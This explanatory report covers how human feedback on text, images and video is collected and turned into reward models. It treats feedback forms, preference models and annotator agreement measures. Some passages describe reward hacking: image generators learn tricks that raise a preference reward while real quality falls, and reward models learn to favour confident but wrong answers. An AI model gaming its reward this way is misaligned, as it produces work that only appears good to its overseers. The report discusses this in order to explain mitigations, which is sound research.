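# Collecting human feedback on text, images and video: how the form of the answer affects reliability and reward learning

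## What people judge, how they answer, and how a reward is learned

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores every behaviour, and the system learns by trial and error to score highly. For many tasks, such as giving helpful answers or making good-looking pictures, nobody knows how to write that rule. In RLHF, people judge samples of the system's output, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the system trains on those predictions. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers what people want from what they choose. They credit a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and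 colleagues with popularising the method in its present form. Developers of language models adopted it, and developers of image and video generators now use it too.

Suppose a user asks how to tie a bowline knot. A model could answer with a written explanation, a picture or a ten-second video. The person who judges the answer, called the annotator, has a different task in each case. Annotators may be crowd workers, experts or ordinary users.

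The annotator has to read the written explanation step by step, and unless they already know the knot, they can only be sure the steps work by trying them with a rope. Fluent, confident instructions are easy to approve even when they are wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which people favoured assertive answers over factual ones, because facts are hard to check without outside help.

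An annotator can tell almost at once whether a picture looks good, but checking whether it is right takes longer. In a picture of a hand and a rope, for example, the annotator has to check that the rope crosses over and under itself in the correct places, that the hand has five fingers, and that the rope is red if the user asked for red. Some developers collect these judgements separately. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes several reward models built from distinct sets of human preference labels, including one for how well the image matches the text and one for portraits, which covers anatomy, facial proportions and skin.

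A video can have all the faults of a picture, as well as faults that appear over time. In a video of a knot being tied, the rope may slide through itself, or the clip may look good throughout but end with no knot. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models*, point out that small errors in single frames build up as a clip goes on, and that the goals conflict, since a more stable video tends to be less expressive. What annotators attend to therefore depends a good deal on their instructions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, had professional annotators judge visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt separately. After an hour of training, the fifteen annotators of *WorldReasonBench* (2026) judged whether each video carried out the change implied by the starting image and prompt, rather than only how attractive it was.

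### Two meanings of "modality"

Papers in this field use "modality" for two different things. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses it for what a person judges, which can be text, images, video, audio or 3D objects. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "feedback modalities" for the ways a person answers, which are demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. This report calls the first the medium and the second the form of feedback.

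The medium and the form of the answer can vary independently. In the study by Liu and colleagues, annotators compared videos in pairs and also scored each video from 1 to 5. A statement such as "feedback on video is unreliable" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which form the annotators used.

Most of the feedback that collectors ask for takes one of four forms, although Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish eleven classes and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses six.

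- A comparison is a choice of the better of two outputs, sometimes with a tie allowed. The annotator watches two bowline clips and picks the second.
- A rating is a judgement of one output alone, on a scale. The annotator gives a clip 4 out of 5 for motion. A pass/fail label is a rating with two values and a stated criterion, such as whether the clip ends with a finished bowline.
- A demonstration is an example of the wanted output that the annotator produces. They write the instructions themselves, or film their own hands.
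- Language feedback is a judgement or correction in the annotator's own words: "the loop is right, but the rope goes through the thumb".

Only the demonstration requires the annotator to be able to do the task. For the other three, the annotator just has to recognise good work, which is usually easier. This is a major reason to use RLHF rather than plain imitation.

### The training loop

The loop begins with a model that can already produce passable outputs. For language models, developers normally reach this point by first training the model to imitate demonstrations (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In RLHF, the model being trained is called the policy. Casper and colleagues divide the loop into three steps.

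First, the policy produces outputs and people judge them. Casper and colleagues write the annotator's answer as a function of the person, the output and random noise. They include noise because the same person might answer differently on another day. Collections differ greatly in who the annotators are. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, used about 5 million votes from visitors to Arena, a public site where users compare the outputs of competing models, and filtered out careless voters and low-quality prompts. For *Wan-Image* (2026), an image generator, the developers trained aesthetic experts to annotate and monitored the quality of their annotations. Liu and colleagues used 12 video generators to make 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts, then arranged the videos into 182,000 pairs.

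Second, the developers fit a reward model to the answers. This is usually a pretrained model whose last layer they replace with one that outputs a single number. The reward model scores outputs in place of the annotators, because reinforcement learning requires a score for every output the policy generates and people could not provide scores fast enough.

Third, the policy trains on the reward model's scores. It produces fresh outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point, so that the quantity to maximise is

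$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\hat r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for output $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy before this step, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much their outputs differ, and $\tau$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Without a penalty like this, the policy can learn to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly but people do not like.

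Ban and colleagues observed this problem in images. When they trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev on the preference reward alone, the reward kept rising while the real quality of the pictures levelled off and then fell. The reward model had learned a lot about looks from votes between pictures, but little about whether every requested object was present. They added automatic checks on the content of the picture and cancelled the positive preference reward whenever a detector found a known trick. The resulting generator scored 69 points above the original in blind votes on Arena.

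Developers can repeat the three steps, collecting new judgements of the improved policy's outputs. They can also leave out the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons but makes the same assumption about how people choose.

The choice of reward model affects how well people like the videos a generator produces. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), researchers trained versions of one video generator, each on the scores of a different reward model, and had people compare the results. The version trained on VideoReward, which Liu and colleagues fitted to human preferences, won 43.3% of its comparisons. A version whose reward model used no human preference labels won 55.4%. Fitting a reward model to human judgements therefore does not guarantee a good reward, even when people judge the results.

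### Fitting a reward to ratings and to comparisons

With ratings, the fitting is ordinary regression. If the annotator gave output $y$ the rating $z$, the loss is the squared error

$$\big(r(x,y) - z\big)^2$$

and training makes its average over all ratings as small as possible. A prediction of 3.2 for a clip that received a 4 costs 0.64. Squared error pulls the prediction towards the mean, so if three annotators give the same clip 2, 4 and 4, the best score for it is about 3.3, which is nobody's opinion. The scores also inherit the annotators' scale use: someone who never gives a 5 drags the predictions down.

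A comparison supplies no number to aim at, only a winner. The standard way round this is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. To fit the rewards, developers look for the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which means minimising

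$$-\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

If the reward model scores the chosen output 2 points above the other, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen output 2 points below, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the annotator's order.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from a simple model of how a person chooses. Each output has a fixed reward, but the person perceives it with a random error and picks whichever output seems better. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the logistic formula follows exactly. On this account inconsistency is useful, because the rate at which people pick the worse output shows how far apart the two rewards are. If annotators never erred, their choices would give only the order of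 the outputs, not the distances between them, as Kaufmann and colleagues also point out.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of reward. Adding 10 to every score leaves each probability unchanged. Voters may prefer the second bowline clip to the first even when neither would teach anyone the knot. A rating, by contrast, is meant to measure how good a single output is.

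The basic formula also doesn't allow for ties. Liu and colleagues used an extension with one more parameter, $\theta$, which sets how readily people declare a tie. They set $\theta$ to 5, which gives two videos with equal rewards a two-in-three chance of being judged a tie. When trained on the same data, the basic model often gave tied videos clearly different scores, while the extended model kept most of the differences near zero.

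### One rule for comparisons and demonstrations

A demonstration looks like a different kind of evidence, since nobody has put any options in front of the annotator. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one rule can cover both. A person picks option $c$ from a set of options $C$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta \cdot r(c))$:

$$P(c \mid C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(c)\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, r(c')\big)}$$

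In a comparison, $C$ contains only the two outputs on the screen, and with $\beta = 1$ the rule is the Bradley–Terry model. In a demonstration, $C$ contains every behaviour the annotator could have shown, such as all the ways of moving a rope for ten seconds or all the texts one might write about a bowline. The annotator is assumed to have searched that set and chosen something near the best of it.

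The number $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks the better option. When $\beta$ is 0, they choose at random. If the rewards of two outputs differ by 1, the person picks the better one 62% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 95% of the time when $\beta$ is 3. In the limit of infinite $\beta$, they always pick the best option available, so every answer becomes a firm constraint on the reward. A comparison then gives one inequality, that A is at least as good as B, while a demonstration gives one for each alternative in the set.

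A single demonstration can carry a lot of information. In a small decision problem, Larian and colleagues found that five demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards more than five comparisons did. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them down more, because they can include pairs of poor behaviours that a good demonstrator would never show.

The weak point is the set of options $C$. Everyone can see the options in a comparison, but the developer has to guess them for a demonstration, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse reward. The danger seems greatest when annotators can judge something but cannot produce it. For example, someone who draws badly and sketches a bowline knot has picked the best of the few drawings they can make. If the developer takes $C$ to be all possible pictures, the rule treats the wobbly lines as the annotator's preference.

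Jeon and colleagues extend the rule to other answers by first translating each answer into behaviour. An instruction to a robot such as "Avoid the rug" stands for all the routes that stay off the rug, and its reward is the average of those routes' rewards. They also cite evidence that when people give a simple reward or punishment, they are responding to how well the robot did relative to what they expected. A punishment then means that the behaviour was worse than expected, not necessarily that it was bad. A pass/fail label without a clear criterion plausibly has the same ambiguity.

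The rule does not account for systematic error. A low $\beta$ describes annotators who make random mistakes, most often on close pairs. If annotators all preferred the confident but wrong instructions for the knot, they would agree with one another, their $\beta$ would look high, and the reward model would learn to reward confidence.

A developer also cannot estimate $\beta$ from the choices alone, because doubling $\beta$ and halving every reward gives exactly the same probabilities. As Kaufmann and colleagues note, estimating it requires some items whose true reward is already known. Most work sets $\beta$ to 1 instead. To learn how consistent the annotators are, a collector has to test them directly, for instance by giving the same items to several people and measuring how often they agree.

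## Measuring how hard a judgement is and how far the answers can be trusted

Before paying for thousands of answers, a collector should run a pilot in which several annotators judge the same few hundred items and each judges some items twice. The pilot can measure reliability, meaning how consistently different annotators, or the same annotator at two times, judge the same item. It can also separately measure validity, meaning how well the answers reflect the quality the collector wants to know about.

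Answers can be reliable without being valid, as when annotators all approve the same confident but wrong instructions for tying a knot. Adding annotators reduces only the errors that differ from person to person. If five people each judge an item correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. But if all five share one misconception about the knot, their majority vote is no more accurate than any one person's answer.

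### Agreement between annotators

The simplest measure of reliability is raw agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same answer. Its weakness is that people also agree by accident. Two annotators who pass nearly every clip without watching will agree on nearly every clip. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

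Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement two people would reach if each assigned labels at their usual rates without looking at the items. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Suppose two annotators judge whether each of 200 clips ends with a finished bowline, and they agree on 170 of them, or 85%. If each passes 90% of the clips, they will both pass a clip by chance 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Chance agreement is then 0.82, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. If each passes half the clips, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70.

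| | Each passes 90% | Each passes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 165 clips | 85 clips |
| Both fail | 5 clips | 85 clips |
| They disagree | 30 clips | 30 clips |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Kappa | 0.17 | 0.70 |

Both columns have the same number of disagreements, but when each annotator passes 90% of the clips, the annotators agree on only 5 of the 35 clips that either of them failed. A developer who wanted the reward model to learn what an unfinished knot looks like would have very few reliable examples to train on.

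Real collections show the same effect. In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), three people judged the relevance of engineering documents on a scale from 0 to 2. One pair agreed on 76.7% of items and had a kappa of 0.51, while another agreed on 77.2% and had a kappa of only 0.36. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two sets of scores for the form of legal summaries matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 both where raters agreed on 13 of 14 items and where they agreed on all 14. Perfect agreement normally gives a kappa of 1, but the formula divides zero by zero if every item gets the same label, so the second 0.00 is presumably a convention.

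*Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) describes a dispute among statisticians over whether this "kappa paradox" is a flaw. Gwet objects that kappa's formula treats every label as if the annotator had assigned it at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the items are all alike. Gwet's own coefficient, AC1, assumes little accidental agreement when one label dominates. It gives 0.82 for the clips that annotators mostly passed and 0.70 for the evenly split ones, whereas kappa is higher for the evenly split clips.

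For reward learning, Kraemer's view seems more useful. A reward model learns from differences between outputs, so annotators who agree only that most clips are fine give it little to learn from. Still, a low kappa does not prove that the annotators were careless. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) recommends reporting kappa together with raw agreement and a measure such as AC1. A collector should also report how often annotators used each label, and choose pilot items of mixed quality. Comparisons largely avoid this problem because the collector can randomise which output appears on the left, so each side wins about half the time and chance agreement stays near 0.50.

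Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators. For larger groups, Fleiss' kappa starts from the share of annotator pairs that agree on each item. If two of three annotators pass a clip and one fails it, one of the three pairs agrees, so the clip scores a third. The average of these scores is the observed agreement, and chance agreement is calculated from how often each label appears across all the annotations.

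In their basic form, both kappas treat a 4 against a 5 as being as bad as a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha lets the collector choose a distance between answers:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between different annotators' answers to the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between answers paired at random. If the distance is the squared difference, answers of 4 and 5 are 1 apart, and answers of 1 and 5 are 16 apart. Alpha also allows for missing answers, as *Sparse Probability of Agreement* (2022) notes, which helps in large collections where no annotator sees every item. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio argue that weighted measures of this kind may suit many annotation tasks better than kappa, but that their values are even harder to interpret.

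Alpha counts differences in how annotators use the scale as disagreement. If one annotator always scores a point below another, the two rank every clip identically, but alpha still falls. A rank correlation, which compares only the order, is a useful check. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports both measures for annotators' ratings of how similar two model responses were. Alpha was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning, which shows how much reliability depends on the question.

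*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual thresholds for kappa: above 0.6 is generally acceptable and above 0.8 is strong. These thresholds are conventions, and the two sets of bowline clips fall on opposite sides of 0.6 even though each has exactly 30 disagreements. A smaller pilot also makes the measured agreement less certain. For *SPOT* (2025), a collection of French online conversations, annotators labelled 500 items with a raw agreement of 90.7% and a 95% confidence interval of 88.3% to 93.1%. With 50 items, the same agreement would be uncertain by about 8 points either way.

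### Two-way and three-way answers

Raw agreement depends on how many answers people can choose from. Two annotators who guess between A and B agree half the time. If they can also declare a tie and use all three answers equally often, they agree by guessing only a third of the time. So 70% agreement on a two-way answer and 60% on a three-way answer both give a kappa of 0.40, although the first looks better.

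Allowing ties also changes which items count towards the agreement rate. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared chatbots' answers and could vote for a tie. *MindTailor* (2026) reports that human agreement in that study was about 63% with ties included and 81% without. If people had used the three answers equally often, 63% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.45, the same as 72% agreement on a two-way choice. By that estimate, about half of the 18-point rise comes from having fewer answers to choose from, and the rest presumably comes from leaving out the close pairs, which are the hardest to judge.

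A collector who wants to compare two projects should either give annotators the same options in both or drop ties from both, and should report how many ties there were.

### The same annotator twice

Two annotators may disagree because they have different standards or because one of them answered carelessly. Showing each annotator some items twice, called a test–retest measure, helps to separate these explanations.

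In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of text responses and repeated 75 of the comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had first called it "slightly better". The researchers kept only the "much better" answers for testing models.

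Annotators who repeat their earlier answer 68% of the time may be giving their settled preference more often than that. On a two-way choice, a person who gives their settled preference 80% of the time, with independent slips, will match their earlier answer 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Two people with identical tastes and the same rate of slips would also agree only 68% of the time, which limits how much agreement to expect between annotators.

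In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators rated how similar pairs of responses were. They saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the two responses in reversed order, and no repeated rating moved by more than one point on the five-point scale. However, agreement between annotators about meaning was low, probably because they had steady but different ideas of what "similar in meaning" required. Clearer instructions might fix this. Reversing the order is important when annotators choose between two outputs, because someone who always picks the left-hand one would look perfectly consistent if the pair came back in the same order.

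Repeating a question cannot detect a mistake that someone makes every time, and if the delay is short, people may remember their first answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some unstable answers may not express a real preference at all.

Researchers can also repeat a whole collection with new annotators. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) reports one repeated task in which the agreement score differed by 0.21 between two rounds, so a single pilot can be misleading.

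Some papers report split-half reliability instead. The researchers divide the votes randomly into halves, estimate the average preferences in each, and check whether the averages match. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertisements in chatbot answers, reports values of about 0.97. This is good evidence that the averages are stable, but little evidence that individuals agree with each other. If 60% of people prefer A to B, two large halves will both show about 60%, while two people picked at random will agree only 52% of the time.

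### Items with a known answer

To measure validity, a collector has to check the answers against something outside them. The easiest way is to mix in items whose right answer is already known, such as a clip in which a rope plainly passes through itself, and count how many annotators get them right. *LLMAdBench* used an attention question with a verifiable answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* included pairs of identical responses to see whether annotators noticed they were identical.

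Easy known-answer items, such as a pair of identical texts, mostly catch people who are not paying attention. An annotator can pass these and still misjudge a subtle error in a knot, so a pilot also needs known-answer items as hard as the real ones. These are difficult to make for matters of taste, where the "known" answer may only be someone else's opinion. When OpenAI hired annotators for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, it measured how often they agreed with the researchers and used 75% as a soft cut-off, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). This is a sound test of whether annotators will apply the researchers' standards, but it cannot show whether users would share those standards.

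### Time, confidence and mental load

The time an annotator spends on each answer is easy to record, but it varies a lot between people. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators judged 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words each, and the median time per pair ranged from 108 seconds for one annotator to 418 for another. The researchers also tracked each person's pace through the session to look for fatigue and rushing. Breaks distort the recorded times, so *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) removed times far from the median.

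Very short response times are a good reason to discard answers, but time is a poor guide to the quality of an individual answer. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where people checked labels suggested by an AI system, accurate and inaccurate answers both took 55 seconds on average. People who spent longer on the task overall were more accurate but also made more unnecessary corrections.

Annotators' stated confidence can help find close pairs and unclear instructions, but an annotator who misunderstands what they are judging may be completely sure of the wrong answer.

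Mental load is how much of a person's working memory a task occupies. Researchers usually ask people to report it, often with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that covers mental demand, effort and frustration, among other things. They can also measure it indirectly by adding a small second task, such as responding to a signal while judging a clip. Slower responses presumably mean that the judging leaves people less attention to spare. High load may make answers worse later in a long session, but researchers can't tell from a load score alone whether this happened.

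### Four forms of feedback measured together

In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) used most of these measures of effort in one experiment. They recruited 150 crowd workers and kept 144 after removing partial and duplicate entries. Half worked with a lunar-lander game, in which a spacecraft has to land upright between two flags, and half worked with image captions. Everyone used four forms of feedback, with five questions for each, and they balanced the order of the forms across participants.

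- For showing, a demonstration, participants flew the lander themselves with the keyboard or typed a one-word caption.
- For a thumbs up or down, a pass/fail label, they judged one video of a landing or one caption.
- For choosing, a comparison, they picked the better of two videos or of two captions.
- For marking, they used a slider to select the best part of one video, or a grid to select the parts of the image that best justified the caption.

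While answering, participants also had to press a key whenever a coloured circle turned pink, and slower reactions indicated higher load. Participants rated their confidence after each question on a four-point scale, and after each form they rated its mental effort on a nine-point scale. At the end they ranked the four forms. Apart from the final ranking, the table shows only statistically significant differences.

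| Measure | Lunar-lander videos | Image captions |
|---|---|---|
| Load, from reactions to the circle | Higher for showing than for thumbs | Lower for marking than for all others |
| Mental effort, as reported | Highest for marking; higher for choosing than for thumbs | Highest for marking |
| Time per answer | Longest for marking; longer for choosing than for showing or thumbs | Longest for marking |
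| Confidence in the answer | Higher for showing and thumbs than for choosing and marking | Highest for showing, then thumbs, then choosing and marking |
| Order of preference | Showing, choosing, thumbs, marking | Thumbs, choosing, showing, marking |

Participants also found marking the most frustrating and the hardest to use with both kinds of material. Demonstrations did better than Koppol and colleagues had expected. They had predicted that a form would become harder as the number of possible answers grew, and demonstrations allow the most answers. They suggest that people flying the lander do not consider every possible route, just as people writing a caption do not consider every word they know.

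The two measures of load contradicted each other. People said marking captions took the most effort, yet they reacted to the circle fastest while doing it. Koppol and colleagues suggest that the longer time spent on marking gave people more chances to respond. This seems plausible, because someone marking a still image can pause to look at the circle, unlike someone flying a lander. For work that annotators do at their own pace, reported effort and time are probably the safer measures. Preference was not a substitute for either, since people working with the lander ranked choosing above a thumbs up or down even though it took longer and felt harder.

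The experiment's main gap is that Koppol and colleagues did not test whether the answers were correct. They had made equal numbers of successful and failed landings, so they could have checked the thumbs-up and thumbs-down answers against these outcomes. Five questions for each form of answer are also too few to show how people cope with a full day of annotation.

### Newer measurements

*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) compared forms of feedback on videos of a kitchen robot. Ten adults with paralysis took an average of 4 minutes 10 seconds to complete a questionnaire about the robot's settings and 6 minutes 16 seconds to give feedback in their own words, but the feedback in their own words scored lower on mental and physical demand. Comparing every pair required 153 answers, and participants managed about 41, at roughly 44 seconds each, before the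 researchers stopped them at 30 minutes. The number of comparisons therefore seems to have been the main burden, so a pilot should estimate the total effort needed to learn a usable reward as well as the effort per answer.

*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026, written in 2022) reports a larger study, in which 360 participants each used one of six rating, comparison or ranking interfaces to improve text summaries or the colours of photos. Comparing two photos took less time than rating one on a slider, but the times for summaries did not differ significantly. With Koppol's lander videos, choosing between two had taken longer than giving a thumbs up or down, so whether a comparison is faster than a rating seems to depend on both the medium and the kind of rating. Ou and colleagues also found that people who had to rank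 summaries without ties ticked "I don't know" more often. They measured satisfaction but did not include items with a known answer.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy, time and confidence in *DxHF*. They asked 160 people to choose the more helpful of two long texts, using either a plain display or one that split the texts into separate claims. Accuracy was 61.6% with the plain display and 66.3% with the claims display, which took 18 seconds longer on average. The "correct" answers were earlier annotators' votes, so the plain-display figure shows modest agreement between two groups of people, who could both be wrong.

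Ways of collecting feedback that take similar effort can differ in validity. The clearest evidence is an experiment by Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), reported in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted crates beside a robot and gave a thumbs up or down on whether it kept enough distance. Some answered when a prompt appeared after every third crate, and the others answered whenever they chose. The researchers found no credible difference in mental load or in time per answer. But volunteered answers were much more closely related than prompted ones to how safe people later said they had felt. Prompted answers were positive 93% of the time and volunteered ones 78%, possibly because the prompt appeared just as the robot had finished a delivery.

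## What comparison and rating ask of the annotator

To give a bowline clip 4 out of 5, an annotator needs some idea of what a 4 looks like. To compare two clips, they only have to decide which is better. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone built a theory of measurement on such comparisons. Like the later Bradley–Terry model, his theory assumes that people perceive each thing with a random error and pick whichever seems better, but in his theory the errors follow a normal curve. Researchers can use people's choices alone to estimate how far apart two things are, so annotators don't have to agree on what a number means.

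Even specialists find it hard to agree on numerical scores. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to score Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. The experts saw reference paintings for the different scores before they started and could return to them at any time, but each expert's average score still fell anywhere from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s they gave ranged from 10% to 81%. Three groups of experts judged different kinds of painting, which may explain some of the spread but probably not most of it.

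### How much a shared scale matters

A simple model treats a score as the sum of three parts:

$$s_{ij} = q_j + b_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $q_j$ is the quality of output $j$, $b_i$ is annotator $i$'s offset (how far they tend to score above or below other people), and $e_{ij}$ is random noise. Video quality researchers have used this model since 2014, according to *Notation for Subject Answer Analysis* (2019).

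Suppose two clips differ in quality by 0.5 points, annotators' offsets have a standard deviation of 0.8, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.5. If a different annotator scores each clip, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.8² + 2 × 0.5²), or 1.33, and the better clip gets the higher score about 65% of the time. If one annotator scores both, their offset cancels out, the standard deviation falls to √(2 × 0.5²), or 0.71, and the better clip gets the higher score about 76% of the time.

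Thurstone's model also gives 76% for a direct comparison if comparing two clips is exactly as noisy as scoring each of them. The whole advantage in this example therefore comes from having one person judge both clips. A collector can get the same advantage with ratings by giving all the outputs for a prompt to the same annotator.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues tested whether evaluations of machine translation are more repeatable when one person marks the errors in all the translations of a document. They resampled professional translators' work to simulate many evaluations, and checked how often a repeat preserved every significant difference between translation systems. Giving one person all the translations roughly doubled that rate for English to German.

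The other remedy is to standardise the scores by subtracting each annotator's average and dividing by the standard deviation of their scores. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and each annotator scores 50 random clips, subtracting the averages alone raises the share of correct orderings between two annotators from 65% to about 75%. With five clips each, the share rises only to about 68% because the averages are unreliable. Riley and colleagues found that standardising helped most when they had not given one person all the versions of a document, so the benefits of the two remedies partly overlap.

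Standardising can also remove real differences. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) points out that an annotator with a low average may have received worse pictures. Standardising also works awkwardly on a five-point scale, where scores bunch at a few values. For ratings of written critiques of image edits, *ReasonEdit* (2026) replaces each score with its percentile among that annotator's own scores. A 5 from someone who gives it to 40% of items then counts for less than a 5 from someone who gives it to 4%.

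Li and Bampis (2016), in *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements*, object that standardising scores loses the original scale, so nobody can tell afterwards whether a clip was good or merely better than the rest. They instead estimate together the quality of each video, how harshly or generously and how inconsistently each viewer scores, and how hard each scene is to judge. Rippling water in the dark, for instance, is harder to judge than a bright blue sky. Erratic viewers then count for less, so the researchers don't have to discard them. However, the collector needs different viewers to rate some of the same clips in order to tell a harsh viewer from a bad set of clips.

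None of these corrections accounts for annotators changing how they use the scale as they work. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked crowd workers to rate how positive or negative words and short phrases were on a nine-point scale. When workers saw the same term again, minutes to days later, they changed their rating 37% of the time, and more often after longer gaps.

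### What comparisons cost

A plain comparison forces a choice even when the annotator can hardly see a difference. By the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators choose correctly 95% of the time when the reward gap is 3 and 73% when it is 1, but only 55% when it is 0.2. At 55%, a collector would need about 70 independent votes for the majority to be right 80% of the time. Votes on close pairs still have some value, because an even split suggests the outputs are close, but a single vote looks the same whether the annotator was sure or guessing.

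Agreement on comparisons depends heavily on which pairs the collector chose. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), annotators who compared how well captions matched images agreed 95% of the time, partly because many pairs were far apart in quality.

Comparison also requires the annotator to keep two outputs in mind. This is easy with two pictures side by side, but someone who watches two clips in turn has to remember the first while watching the second. In the lander experiment by Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, people reported that choosing between videos took more effort than giving one a thumbs up or down.

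Annotators comparing two outputs also have no way to report that both are bad. A reward model can therefore learn which of two failures people dislike less without learning that both are failures.

Finally, there are many more pairs than outputs. Ten outputs form 45 pairs, and 50 form 1,225. Zhao and colleagues had experts compare about half the pairs within each group of 50 paintings. The comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time in total and the ratings about 7, although experts typically spent 21 to 28 seconds on a pair and 12 to 46 seconds on a single painting.

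A collector rarely needs every pair. Nine comparisons are enough to link ten outputs, but the choice of pairs affects the error. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, showed that comparing each item only with its neighbours in a line is inefficient, because small errors build up along the line. For a fixed number of answers, the total squared error can grow with at least the cube of the number of items. The error grows only with the square if the collector compares every item with one common item or spreads the comparisons evenly over all the pairs.

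### When comparing beats scoring

If people compared two items by silently scoring each and picking the higher, their direct comparisons would be no more accurate than comparisons derived from one person's scores. Shah and colleagues tested this with seven tasks. They gave each task to 100 crowd workers, randomly assigned to either score items or compare them. They converted each worker's scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items the worker had scored higher, counting a tie as half an error. Since both scores came from the same worker, any fixed offset in that worker's scoring would cancel out.

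| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of advertising tag-lines | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of image search results | 31% | 35% |

Comparing gave fewer errors than scoring in six of the seven tasks, though some of the gaps were small. The last two tasks had no correct answers, so their "errors" are disagreements between workers. These two tasks most resemble the judgements people make in RLHF, and comparison had little or no advantage in them. Workers also finished the comparison version of every task sooner, but the times are for whole tasks, so they do not show that one comparison is faster than one score.

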